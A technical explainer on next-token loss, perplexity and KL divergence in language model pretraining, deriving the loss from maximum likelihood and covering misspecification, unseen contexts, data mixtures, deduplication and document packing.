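# Maximum-likelihood training of autoregressive language models: what next-token prediction guarantees and what it does not

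## Language models, their training stages and the loss they report

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a sentence, it assigns each word or word fragment in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Developers train a language model by adjusting the parameters of a neural network, often many billions of them, to reduce its loss on a very large body of text. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the text that actually follows. Developers then compute the loss on held-out text, which they kept out of training, and use the result to compare models.

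### Tokens and sampling

Language models process text as tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or sometimes a single byte. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has about 100,000 entries for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 200,000 for GPT-4o. Most common English words are one token each, while a rare surname may take four or five.

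At each position in a text, the network computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials, so that every probability is positive and they add up to one. After "I really like", the model might assign a probability of 0.12 to "the", 0.09 to "this", 0.01 to "chocolate" and tiny amounts to nearly everything else. After "I really like dark", the probability of "chocolate" would be far higher. Such a model is autoregressive, meaning that it gives a text's probability as a product of next-token probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it.

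To generate text, software draws a token at random according to the model's table of probabilities, appends it, and runs the model on the longer text. This process, called sampling, repeats until the software draws the marker that ends the text. Two runs from the same opening usually diverge within a few tokens. Many products also adjust the probabilities before drawing. Lowering the "temperature", for instance, shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. What a user reads is therefore not always a draw from the model's own distribution. Measuring the loss requires no sampling, because the text already exists and the software only looks up the probability that the model gave to each token.

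### Next-token loss and perplexity

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and a model gives the following probabilities (invented here).

| Tokens so far | Actual next token | Probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start of text) | I | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| I | really | 0.02 | 3.91 |
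| I really | like | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The last column adds up to 12.21, and dividing by four tokens gives 3.05. This is the next-token loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each actual next token. It is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Its unit is the nat, and dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts it to bits, here 4.40 per token.

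Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 21. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 in 21 would have the same perplexity. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 100,000 and a loss of 11.5.

Because of the logarithm, halving a probability always adds 0.69 to the sum, whether it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.0002 to 0.0001. A token that the model gave a very low probability therefore adds a lot to the loss when it occurs. If the model had given "chocolate" a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, with the other three predictions unchanged, the loss on the sentence would be 4.20 and the perplexity 67. The loss would be infinite if a token with probability zero occurred, but the softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero.

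The loss at each position depends only on the probability the model gives to the actual next token. If that token gets 0.01 after "I really like", the other 0.99 could go to sensible continuations or to gibberish, and the loss on this sentence would be the same. Over a large corpus, favoring gibberish leads to a higher loss, because the sensible continuations occur in other sentences and the gibberish does not.

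### Entropy and KL divergence

Even a perfect model would not reach a loss of zero, because the next token is seldom certain. Entropy measures the uncertainty that remains. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined it for a set of outcomes with probabilities p as

H(p) = −Σ p log p,

which is the average negative log probability of the outcome when the probabilities in use are the true ones. It is zero only if one outcome is certain, and it is largest when all outcomes are equally likely.

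A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats per toss, compared with 0.693 nats, or one bit, for a fair coin. In the long run, a forecaster who gives heads a probability of 0.9 on every toss will have an average loss of 0.325 nats, and no forecaster can do better.

Now let the forecaster wrongly treat the coin as fair. Each toss costs −ln 0.5 = 0.693 whichever way it lands, which is 0.368 more than necessary. This surplus is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the true distribution p to the forecast q:

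KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368.

The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, taken under the first distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q agree.

The divergence is also not symmetric. If the roles are swapped, so that the coin is fair and the forecaster believes in the 0.9 bias, the sum becomes 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511. The value changes because the average now runs over tosses of the fair coin, half of which are tails, the outcome the forecaster badly underestimates. The difference between the two directions can be infinite. If the true coin has the 0.9 bias and the forecaster gives tails a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite, because tails do come up. If the coin has two heads and the forecaster gives tails a probability of 0.1, the divergence is only 0.105. Next-token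 training lowers the divergence with the data distribution as its first argument, so it penalizes a model heavily for ruling out text that people do write and rather lightly for leaving some probability on text that nobody would write.

The coin's loss is the sum of 0.325 that no forecaster can remove and 0.368 that better forecasting would remove. A language model's loss has the same two parts, an entropy floor and an excess loss above it. Both parts are easy to compute for the coin, but for text a developer can measure only their sum, because nobody knows the true distribution of English.

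### The stages of training

Pretraining begins with random parameters. As Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, sets out the procedure, the training program takes a stretch of text, has the model compute its probabilities for each next token, works out the loss, and then uses backpropagation, a method for finding how each parameter affects the loss, to adjust the parameters so that this text becomes more probable. It repeats this over an enormous corpus, in the hope that the regularities picked up from one text help to predict others. Most assistants then go through further stages, each with its own target:

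- Pretraining minimises the average next-token loss over a very large and mixed corpus, which amounts to maximum-likelihood estimation, the statistical method of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable.
- Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same loss on a much smaller set of example responses, written or selected to show how an assistant should reply.
- Preference optimisation raises the probability of responses that human or automated judges preferred, relative to ones they rejected, usually with some restraint on how far the model may drift from its starting point.
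- Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards maximises the average score of the model's own sampled answers, where a program does the scoring, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running tests on a piece of code.

A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not trained further. The other three stages together make up post-training. Raschka's rule of thumb is that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. This is a practitioner's summary rather than a measured result, but it fits how developers divide the work.

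The "pretraining loss" a company reports is that of the base model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). So two products built on the same base model have the same pretraining loss, however differently they behave. The loss can therefore miss large improvements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, attributes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to post-training and the shift to reasoning models, because GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining loss, though this inference relies on one company's chart.

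### From Shannon's tables to GPT

The idea of writing text by repeated prediction predates computers that could do it well. Shannon's 1948 paper treated a source of text as a process that chooses symbols one after another, with probabilities that depend on earlier choices. He produced samples by hand to show how such a process approaches English. For letter pairs, he opened a book at random and wrote down a letter, then turned to another page, read until he found that letter, and wrote down the one after it. The same method with pairs of words produced the sequence "attack on an English writer that the character of this". He stopped there because the next step would have taken too much work.

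Three years later, Shannon turned from generating text to measuring how predictable it is. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) describes experiments in which a person guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, learning the right answer after each guess. In one passage of 129 characters, including spaces, 89 first guesses were right, and the errors clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables. Guesses improved with more context. Without any context, the best first guess is a space, which is right 18% of the time, but when the subject could see the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right in 80 of 100 cases. From the number of guesses needed at each position, Shannon derived upper and lower bounds on the entropy and estimated that literary English has about one bit per letter, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely and independent.

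For decades the practical predictors were n-gram models, which are tables of how often each word follows the previous two or three. They fail on word combinations that are missing from the training text, as most long combinations are. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) replaced the table with a neural network. Each word got a list of learned numbers, and the network computed next-word probabilities from the lists for the preceding words. Words used in similar ways came to have similar lists, so training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" also raised the probability of "A dog was running in a room". The network had a softmax output and was trained to maximize the log-likelihood of the training text, with a penalty on large weights. On the Brown corpus, about 1.2 million words of mixed English, averaging the best network's predictions with those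 of a three-word table gave a test perplexity of 252, against 312 for the best n-gram model. On 14 million words of Associated Press news, the margin was smaller (109 against 117), and training took three weeks on 40 processors.

OpenAI's GPT models, which began in 2018, kept the softmax and the log-likelihood but changed the network and the scale. They use the transformer, which can draw on thousands of earlier tokens, whereas the 2003 network for the news text drew on five words. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a large enough base model could attempt many tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Later GPT models depend much more on post-training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) presented a system with "built-in thinking" that decides when to reason at length before answering.

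Current models can be compared with Shannon's figure of one bit per character. Greene measured the loss of Qwen3-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on English news articles published a year after the model's release. The result was 0.60 bits per byte, a version of the loss that does not depend on the tokeniser. A byte of plain English is about one character, but the comparison is loose because Shannon's subjects read literary prose without punctuation or capitals. No predictor's average loss can be lower than the entropy of its source, so 0.60 is an approximate upper limit on how unpredictable such news is. The loss also depends on the text. The same model's loss was 1.87 bits per byte on *Finnegans Wake*, which Shannon had cited in 1948 as an extreme case of English with little redundancy.

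### What a developer wants from the number

In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the loss as a common metric for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He also released loss figures for models since GPT-3.5, of which Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, count 13. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own loss curve. He called the loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

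In the more ordinary, less public case, a developer finishes a pretraining run and finds that the loss on held-out text is 0.05 nats per token lower than the previous model's. The developer would like to conclude that the new model's samples read more like human writing, that it will do better on mathematics problems, that its statements are more often true, and that it is a better starting point for reinforcement learning. But the loss is only an average of log probabilities, with the sign reversed, on text that other people wrote. Which of those conclusions does it justify?

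## Deriving next-token prediction from maximum likelihood

Training scores one token at a time but estimates a probability distribution over whole documents. A short derivation connects the two and shows which properties of the fitted model the loss controls and which it does not.

### From a corpus to a sum of losses

Suppose a corpus holds N documents, and treat each one as an independent draw from a distribution p over texts. Nobody can write p down. It stands for whatever mix of authors, websites and filters produced the corpus. A model with parameters θ defines its own distribution over texts, q. The likelihood of θ is the probability that the model gives to the entire corpus, which for independent documents is a product:

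L(θ) = q(document 1) × q(document 2) × … × q(document N).

Maximum likelihood means choosing the θ that makes this product as large as possible.

The chain rule of probability then splits each document into tokens. For a document of three tokens,

q(x₁x₂x₃) = q(x₁) × q(x₂ | x₁) × q(x₃ | x₁x₂) × q(end | x₁x₂x₃),

and a longer document just has more factors. The rule is exact. By definition, q(x₂ | x₁) is the probability that a text starts with x₁x₂ divided by the probability that it starts with x₁, so the intermediate terms cancel when the factors are multiplied. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, make the same point in reverse: anyone who takes the next-token probabilities of a known distribution over finite texts and multiplies them gets that distribution back.

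In principle, predicting from left to right does not limit the distributions over text that a model can represent. A detective novelist may choose the culprit first and write towards the ending, but that choice affects the probabilities of the earlier words, and a product of conditionals can represent this effect. Left-to-right prediction is limiting only if the model cannot use the whole preceding text, as with n-gram tables that used only the previous two or three words.

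Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The logarithm is an increasing function, so the same θ maximises both. There is a practical reason for the step too. A document of 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 3 nats has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰³, which is far too small for an ordinary floating-point number. Finally, reverse the sign and divide by M, the number of tokens in the corpus:

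−(1/M) ln L(θ) = (1/M) Σ −ln q(actual token | tokens before it).

The right-hand side is the next-token loss. M does not depend on θ, so the parameters that minimize the loss are exactly those that maximize the likelihood.

Independence is the most obviously false assumption here, since documents quote and copy one another. Developers also cut long documents into pieces and treat the pieces as separate data points. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a set of university course notes, states that this breaks the assumption but describes the observed harm as minimal. Real training runs also depart from the derivation in other ways, mostly in data handling.

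During training, each prediction must also condition on the tokens that really came before, because the product of the factors has to equal the probability of the real document. If a model favours "tea" after "I really like" and the text has "chocolate", the next prediction still starts from "I really like chocolate". Practitioners call this teacher forcing, a name that *Professor Forcing* (2016) credits to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. Critics have objected that a model generating text has to continue from its own tokens, which it never sees in training. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, answers that using the true context follows from maximum likelihood and the chain rule, so it is required as long as log-likelihood is the only criterion. Scheduled sampling, a method from 2015, replaces some of the true tokens with the model's own predictions. According to *Formal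 Aspects of Language Modeling*, the resulting estimate no longer converges to the true distribution even with unlimited data. Errors can still build up in long generated texts, which is a reason to want a different objective, but teacher forcing is the correct way to compute the log-likelihood.

### When the product is a probability distribution

The chain rule derives next-token probabilities from a distribution over texts. A neural network supplies only the next-token probabilities, and their product is a proper distribution over texts only under certain conditions.

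The next-token probabilities for each context must sum to one, which the softmax ensures. The tokens also need a fixed order, such as left to right or right to left, and each prediction must use only the tokens earlier in that order. Models such as BERT violate this condition because they predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Multiplying their predicted probabilities gives a pseudo-likelihood rather than the probability of the sentence.

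The end token lets texts of different lengths share one distribution. Without it, the probabilities of all texts of each length would sum to one, so the total over all lengths would be infinite. With it, "A" and "A B" are separate outcomes in the same distribution, so probability assigned to one is unavailable to the other. The end token's probability after a text x is the probability that the document is exactly x, given that it begins with x.

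Even with an end token, a model can assign some probability to texts that never end. Du and colleagues give an example with two letters, *a* and *b*. Until the first *b*, the model assigns probability 0.7 to *a*, 0.2 to *b* and 0.1 to the end token. After a *b*, it can only produce another *b*. Each next-token distribution sums to one, but the finite texts together have a probability of only 0.1/(1 − 0.7) = 1/3. The remaining 2/3 goes to texts in which *b* repeats forever.

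Requiring the end token to have a positive probability everywhere does not solve this. In another of their examples, a recurrent network ends the text at step t with probability 1/(eᵗ + 1). This probability is always positive, but it shrinks so fast that finite texts have a total probability of only about 0.70. If it shrank like 1/(t + 1), the text would be certain to end. Whether the text is certain to end depends on whether the sum of the end probabilities over all steps grows without limit.

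Du and colleagues call a model tight if it assigns zero probability to texts that never end, and they prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. The network's internal values stay bounded however long the text gets, so the end token's probability cannot fall below some positive constant. Such a transformer therefore defines a probability distribution over finite texts, though the constant may be tiny, so the texts can still be very long. The paper also shows that n-gram tables fitted by maximum likelihood are tight.

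### A corpus of three documents

For example, suppose a corpus contains the documents "A B", "A B" and "A C", each followed by an end token. Every document starts with A and ends after its second letter, so the best fit gives each A and each end token a probability of 1. Only the token after A is uncertain. If the model gives B a probability of b and C a probability of 1 − b, the log-likelihood of the corpus is 2 ln b + ln(1 − b). Its derivative, 2/b − 1/(1 − b), is zero at b = 2/3, the fraction of documents in which B follows A.

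| Prediction | Occurrences | Best fit | Loss | Even split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at the start | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B after A | 2 | 2/3 | 0.811 | 1/2 | 1.386 |
| C after A | 1 | 1/3 | 1.099 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| End after B or C | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | | 1.910 | | 2.079 |

The best fit gives the corpus a probability of (2/3) × (2/3) × (1/3) = 4/27, so its total loss is −ln(4/27) = 1.910, or 0.212 per token over nine tokens. A model that splits its probability evenly between B and C has a total loss of 2.079, or 0.231 per token. A softmax model can only approach a loss of 1.910, because a probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite score.

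The even split's total loss is 0.170 nats higher than the best fit's. This gap is three times the KL divergence from the corpus frequencies to the even split, (2/3) ln(4/3) + (1/3) ln(2/3) = 0.0566, because the model makes this prediction three times in the corpus.

The per-token average does not show how the loss is distributed. Six of the nine tokens have zero loss, and the three uncertain ones average 0.637 nats even with the best fit. The two models differ by only 0.019 nats per token, although one gives the correct two-to-one odds of B against C and the other gives even odds.

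### Expected loss and the KL divergence

The gap equals the divergence for any distribution. For every text x,

−ln q(x) = −ln p(x) + ln(p(x)/q(x)).

Averaging both sides over texts from p gives

expected loss per document = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The entropy H(p) does not depend on θ, so training can reduce the expected loss only by reducing the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model. In the three-document corpus, where the corpus frequencies replace p, the even split's loss of 2.079 consists of 1.910 of entropy and 0.170 of divergence, up to rounding. Because the chain rule applies to p as well as q, the divergence between whole texts is also the sum of the expected divergences at each token.

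Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a lecture for an introductory statistics course, shows why the second term is never negative. By Jensen's inequality, the average of −ln(q/p) under p is at least −ln of the average of q/p. The average of q/p under p is the total probability that q gives to texts p can produce. That total is at most 1, so its negative logarithm is at least zero. If a model leaks probability and gives finite texts a total of only 1/3, as in the two-letter example, the same inequality shows that the second term is at least ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats per document on any corpus.

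As with the biased coin, the result depends on the order of the two distributions. The next table compares several wrong predictions for the token after A. The true frequencies are 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C, and the token D never occurs.

| Model's probabilities after A | KL(data‖model) | KL(model‖data) |
|---|---|---|
| B 0.99, C 0.01 | 0.905 | 0.356 |
| B 1, C 0 | infinite | 0.405 |
| B 0.6, C 0.3, D 0.1 | 0.105 | infinite |
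| B 1/3, C 1/6, D 1/2 | 0.693 | infinite |

Training minimises the first column. By that measure, putting half of the probability on D, which never occurs, is a smaller error than cutting C's probability to 0.01. Probability on D increases the measure only because it leaves less for B and C. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* concludes that a model fitted this way will spread some probability over every possible string, including gibberish. That does little harm when the model only ranks existing texts, but it can be a problem when software samples from it.

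A developer who cares about the model's samples might prefer to minimise the second column, but that requires knowing p(x) for texts the model produces, which nobody can look up. Minimising the first column requires only samples from p, which a corpus provides. *Rethinking Exposure Bias In Language Modeling* (2019) points out that people who judge a model's output come closer to measuring the second column, because they act as a stand-in for the data distribution and object to text it would not contain. Training and human evaluation can therefore disagree about which of two models is better, even when both are done correctly.

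### The gradient

Gradient descent needs to know how the loss changes with the scores that go into the softmax. Write z for the scores. The loss at one position is

−ln q(actual token) = −z(actual token) + ln Σ exp(z),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Differentiating with respect to the score of a token k gives q(k) − 1 if k is the token that occurred and q(k) if it is not. The gradient is the predicted probability minus the observed one.

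The even-split model predicts B and C with probability 1/2 each after A. On each "A B" document, the gradient of the loss is −1/2 for B's score and +1/2 for C's score. On "A C", the signs are reversed. Over the three documents, the gradients add up to −1/2 for B and +1/2 for C. Training moves the scores against the gradient, so B's score rises and C's falls. When the predicted probabilities reach 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C, the contributions cancel and the scores stop moving. For a token that never occurs after A, such as D, the gradient on each document is positive and equal to the token's predicted probability, so its score falls more slowly as that probability shrinks.

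In a real network, the scores for one context cannot change separately, because the parameters that produce them also affect predictions in millions of other contexts. Backpropagation uses the differences between predicted and observed frequencies to compute each parameter's gradient, and a parameter stops changing when the contributions from all contexts cancel. The predicted and observed frequencies can still differ in any one context at that point.

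### With more data

As the data grow, the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the true parameters if the documents are independent draws from p, a unique setting of the parameters reproduces p exactly, and further regularity conditions hold. This property is called consistency. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* describes the regularity conditions as quite strong. Uniqueness fails for neural networks, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but none of the predictions. For a neural language model, one can therefore hope at most that the distribution converges, not the parameters.

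Consistency also holds only in the limit, and the estimate can be badly off at any finite sample size. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an outcome that has a small true probability. If that probability is 0.01 and the sample has 100 observations, there is a 37% chance that the outcome never appears. Its maximum-likelihood estimate is then zero, and the KL divergence from the true distribution to the estimated one is infinite.

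The other assumption, that the model class contains p, is surely false for human language, a situation statisticians call misspecification. The standard reference is Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, published in Econometrica (1982). *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) summarises the result, which Huber proved in 1967 and White proved later: under suitable conditions, the estimate converges to the parameters that minimise the KL divergence from the truth to the model. The formula for the expected loss shows why. With more data, the average loss approaches H(p) + KL(p‖q). Since H(p) does not depend on the model, minimising the sum minimises the KL term, whether or not that term can reach zero. Stanford's lecture calls the minimising distribution the KL-projection of the truth onto the model class.

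The theorem does not say how well the closest member of the model family fits, or on which texts it fits well. Suppose B follows A 90% of the time and follows D 10% of the time, C follows otherwise, and the model must use the same probability for B in both contexts. If A is nine times as common as D, the best single value is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The divergence is then 0.025 nats after A but 1.238 nats after D, where the model assigns B a probability of 82% instead of 10%. The average over both contexts is 0.146 nats, the lowest any such model can reach. Because "closest" means closest on average over the training text, a model with too little capacity makes its worst errors in contexts that are rare in the corpus.

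*The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that when a model is misspecified, the KL-closest parameter is "the actual target of the fitting procedure", which is dangerous if the researcher wanted to know something else. A developer who wants correct answers to rare questions has the same problem. More data of the same kind brings the estimate closer to its target but doesn't change the target.

Dependence between documents does not necessarily undermine this theory. According to a review by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, a later monograph by White covers dependent and heterogeneous data, but also covers cases in which even convergence to the best approximation fails. A more basic gap is that the theorems concern the parameters with the lowest loss, which gradient descent on a large network is not guaranteed to find.

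### Unrestricted fits and unseen contexts

It might seem that the remedy for misspecification is a model flexible enough to represent anything. But with no restriction on q, the lowest possible training loss belongs to a table of corpus frequencies:

q(next token | context) = count(context followed by that token) / count(context).

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, calls this the empirical next-token distribution. It is the best fit found above for the three-document corpus, but it does not work for new text. Strings of 20 or more tokens seldom occur twice even in a very large corpus, so after about a sentence of new text the count in the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. If a long context occurred only once, the table gives its recorded continuation a probability of 1.

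Izzo measured how closely real models resemble such a table, using the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters and a public training corpus. He compared the predictions by total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions agree and 1 when they share no probability. On a sample balanced across context lengths and frequencies, the match was almost perfect for 20% of contexts, mostly templates and standard code that recur many times with the same continuation. The phrase "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" was at the other extreme. It occurs once in the corpus, so the table gives probability 1 to the token that followed it, while the 12-billion-parameter model spread its probability over hundreds of tokens. On such contexts the model has a higher training loss than the table but predicts new text better.

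Even in contexts that occur at least 10,000 times, where the counts are reliable, the largest model's predictions differed from the table, and the difference tended to be larger when more continuations were possible (a rank correlation of 0.81 with the table's entropy). These models are small by current standards, and the largest two had a faulty initialisation, so the figures may not carry over to frontier models. The results still suggest that abundant data alone does not make a transformer reproduce the frequencies.

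Another of Izzo's results separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the network. The training program cut the corpus into windows of 2,048 tokens and computed the loss only on contexts that began at the start of a window, so the loss is lowest for a table that counts only those contexts. Yet the models agreed equally well with tables built from strings that began one or 1,024 tokens later. The models treated a phrase the same way wherever it began, which maximizing the likelihood does not require and which Izzo attributes to the transformer.

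The likelihood does not constrain predictions after prefixes that the data distribution never produces. In the three-document corpus, no text begins with "B", so the loss includes no prediction after "B", and any continuation fits equally well. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested a small transformer on such prefixes, using an artificial language whose texts consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A prompt such as "abaa" cannot occur in this language, because an a follows a b. The transformer still completed such prompts with matching numbers of a's and b's 44% of the time on average over 20 training runs, while an untrained network never did.

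They then trained two further sets of models with an extra loss on impossible prompts, using completions with unequal numbers for one set and equal numbers for the other. The first set made the numbers match 0% of the time, and the second 83%. The validation losses were 0.0215 for ordinary training, 0.0223 for the unequal completions and 0.0199 for the equal ones. The experiment shows that a developer who had only the losses could not have predicted the behaviour. Both extremes needed additional training data, however, so it does not show that ordinary training would end up at either.

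Arguably, hardly any prefix of real text has a probability of exactly zero, so Reizinger and colleagues also prove a version for prefixes that are merely rare. They take a data distribution in which a long list of worked examples makes the correct answer to the next one the most probable continuation. They then construct a model that matches this distribution except after such lists, where it gives the second most probable answer slightly more probability than the correct one. The KL divergence between the two is at most a constant times the probability of such a list, and that probability shrinks exponentially as the list grows. For any positive tolerance, there is therefore a list long enough that the KL divergence is within the tolerance but the model still gets the answer wrong.

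Real language models often learn from examples in a prompt, as GPT-3 showed. The likelihood barely differs between models that can do this and models that cannot, so Reizinger and colleagues attribute this ability to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and its optimiser to arrive at some well-fitting models rather than others.

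## Setting up the training loss and measuring it comparably

The derivation started from a given corpus, but in a real run the developer decides which documents the corpus contains, how often each one appears and which earlier tokens each prediction can use. These decisions change the distribution that training fits, so two developers who both minimise next-token loss may be estimating different distributions.

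### Mixture weights

Developers pretrain language models on a mix of sources, such as web pages, code and books, and set the proportion of training data drawn from each. If source i has distribution pᵢ and weight wᵢ, training fits the mixture p(x) = Σ wᵢpᵢ(x).

If a model could represent any distribution, the weights would affect its predictions mainly near the start of a document. Suppose code has a weight of 0.1, web text has a weight of 0.9, and a certain opening word is 50 times as common in code. After that word, the probability that the document is code is 5/(5 + 0.9), or 85%. Raising code's weight to 0.3 increases that probability to 96%. After a few lines of code, both probabilities are close to 100%, so the weights hardly affect the predictions. But a real network has limited capacity, and the weights also determine which source's errors it reduces first.

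A common mistake is to compare average losses measured on different data mixtures. If a model has a loss of 2.6 nats per token on web text and 1.0 on code, its average is 2.28 when code supplies 20% of the tokens and 1.96 when code supplies 40%, even though the model is the same. Reporting the loss separately for each source avoids this.

The best training mixture for one kind of text can include other kinds. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, plus a larger model's paraphrases of the same pages. They chose the share of paraphrases that gave the lowest loss on held-out original pages. With 32 paraphrases per page, that loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, although the paraphrases came from a different distribution. If they had measured the loss on held-out text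 that included paraphrases, the results at different shares would not have been comparable.

### Duplicates and repeated epochs

A licence notice that appears 1,000 times in the corpus counts 1,000 times in the likelihood. Deduplication counts each distinct text once, so the target becomes a distribution over distinct texts. Neither the original nor the deduplicated corpus matches the true distribution of English, but heavy duplication uses model capacity to memorize a few texts. If copies of a document are in both the training and held-out sets, the held-out loss will be too low, so developers should remove duplicates before they split the data.

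Passing over the whole corpus several times (each pass is an epoch) multiplies the log-likelihood by a constant, which doesn't move its maximum. The number of passes does affect how close the optimiser gets to that maximum. For a very flexible model, the maximum is the table of corpus frequencies, which fails on new text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports this overfitting in 300-million-parameter models trained on 200 million tokens: the held-out loss fell with the first repetitions and rose after too many. A developer can recognise overfitting when the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss rises.

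### Cutting and packing documents

A transformer trains on windows of fixed length, commonly a few thousand tokens. Preprocessing usually joins all documents into one long stream, with an end token after each, and cuts the stream into these windows. Many windows therefore start in the middle of a document, and training fits a distribution over fragments rather than whole documents.

*Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy process to show that truncating training sequences can do harm even with unlimited data. The first symbol is a fair coin toss, and each later symbol independently matches it with probability 0.9. A model trained on full sequences predicts the second symbol with a loss of 0.325 nats, the entropy of a 0.9 coin. A model trained on sequences that lack their first symbol learns that neighbouring symbols agree with probability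 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. When it receives a full sequence, it applies that probability to the second symbol, for a loss of 0.350 nats. The gap shrinks as more symbols arrive, because they help the model infer the symbol it treats as missing.

In real text, the missing part may be the definition of a variable or the event that a summary refers to. A model trained on the fragment then learns to write names and facts that its context doesn't support. Ding and colleagues instead cut only documents longer than the window, then fit the pieces together with almost no empty space, which needs at most 0.01% more windows. In their tests on models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, scores rose in relative terms by 4.7% on reading comprehension and 16.8% on following the context, and statements that contradicted or went beyond the given text fell by up to 58%. At least for windows of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens,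 these results are hard to reconcile with the description of the harm as minimal in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*.

Packing raises a separate problem. Most documents are shorter than the window, so one window may hold a recipe, a news story and some Python. Unless the program prevents it, the model conditions each prediction on all the earlier text in the window, including text from unrelated documents. If the documents are in random order, the recipe doesn't help predict the Python, and the model has to learn to ignore it. The program can instead mask the other documents. *SkyLadder* (2025) defines a mask that sets the attention scores between different documents to minus infinity, so that no information passes between them. The likelihood of the window is then a product of separate document likelihoods, as in the derivation.

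Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters with and without masking on the same 150 billion tokens. With windows of 8,192 tokens, masking lowered the average perplexity on held-out text from 9.07 to 8.08. On code from GitHub, perplexity fell from 7.50 to 5.01, which is a reduction in loss of about 0.4 nats per token. Masking made training 4% less efficient. The test scored each document on its own, as in the masked model's training, so part of the gap may reflect that match.

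Zhao and colleagues described such masks as uncommon in open-source training code, but a year later the *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) called them typical. The model's developers deliberately left the mask off windows that combine Korean and English, because they wanted the model to use one language when predicting the other. Kim and colleagues also left it off, and placed all paraphrases of a page next to one another. When neighbouring documents are related and there is no mask, the target changes to a distribution in which a document depends on the one before it. A developer can test for a packing mistake by scoring the same held-out documents alone and after unrelated ones, and checking whether the loss differs.

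### Averages and weight decay

Dividing the total loss by the number of tokens leaves the maximum-likelihood estimate unchanged, but averaging within each document and then across documents changes it, because tokens in short documents then count for more. Suppose half of the documents that begin with "Thanks" end there, at a length of two tokens including the end token, and half run to 200 tokens. Maximum likelihood gives the end token a probability of 1/2 after "Thanks". With per-document averages, the token after "Thanks" has a weight of 1/2 in the short documents and 1/200 in the long ones, so the best fit is 0.5/0.505 ≈ 0.99 and samples from the model stop too early.

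The same error can happen by accident when a program averages the loss within small batches that contain different numbers of scored tokens and then averages those averages. Full pretraining windows all have the same number of scored tokens, so the risk is greater in supervised fine-tuning, where programs often leave the prompt out of the loss.

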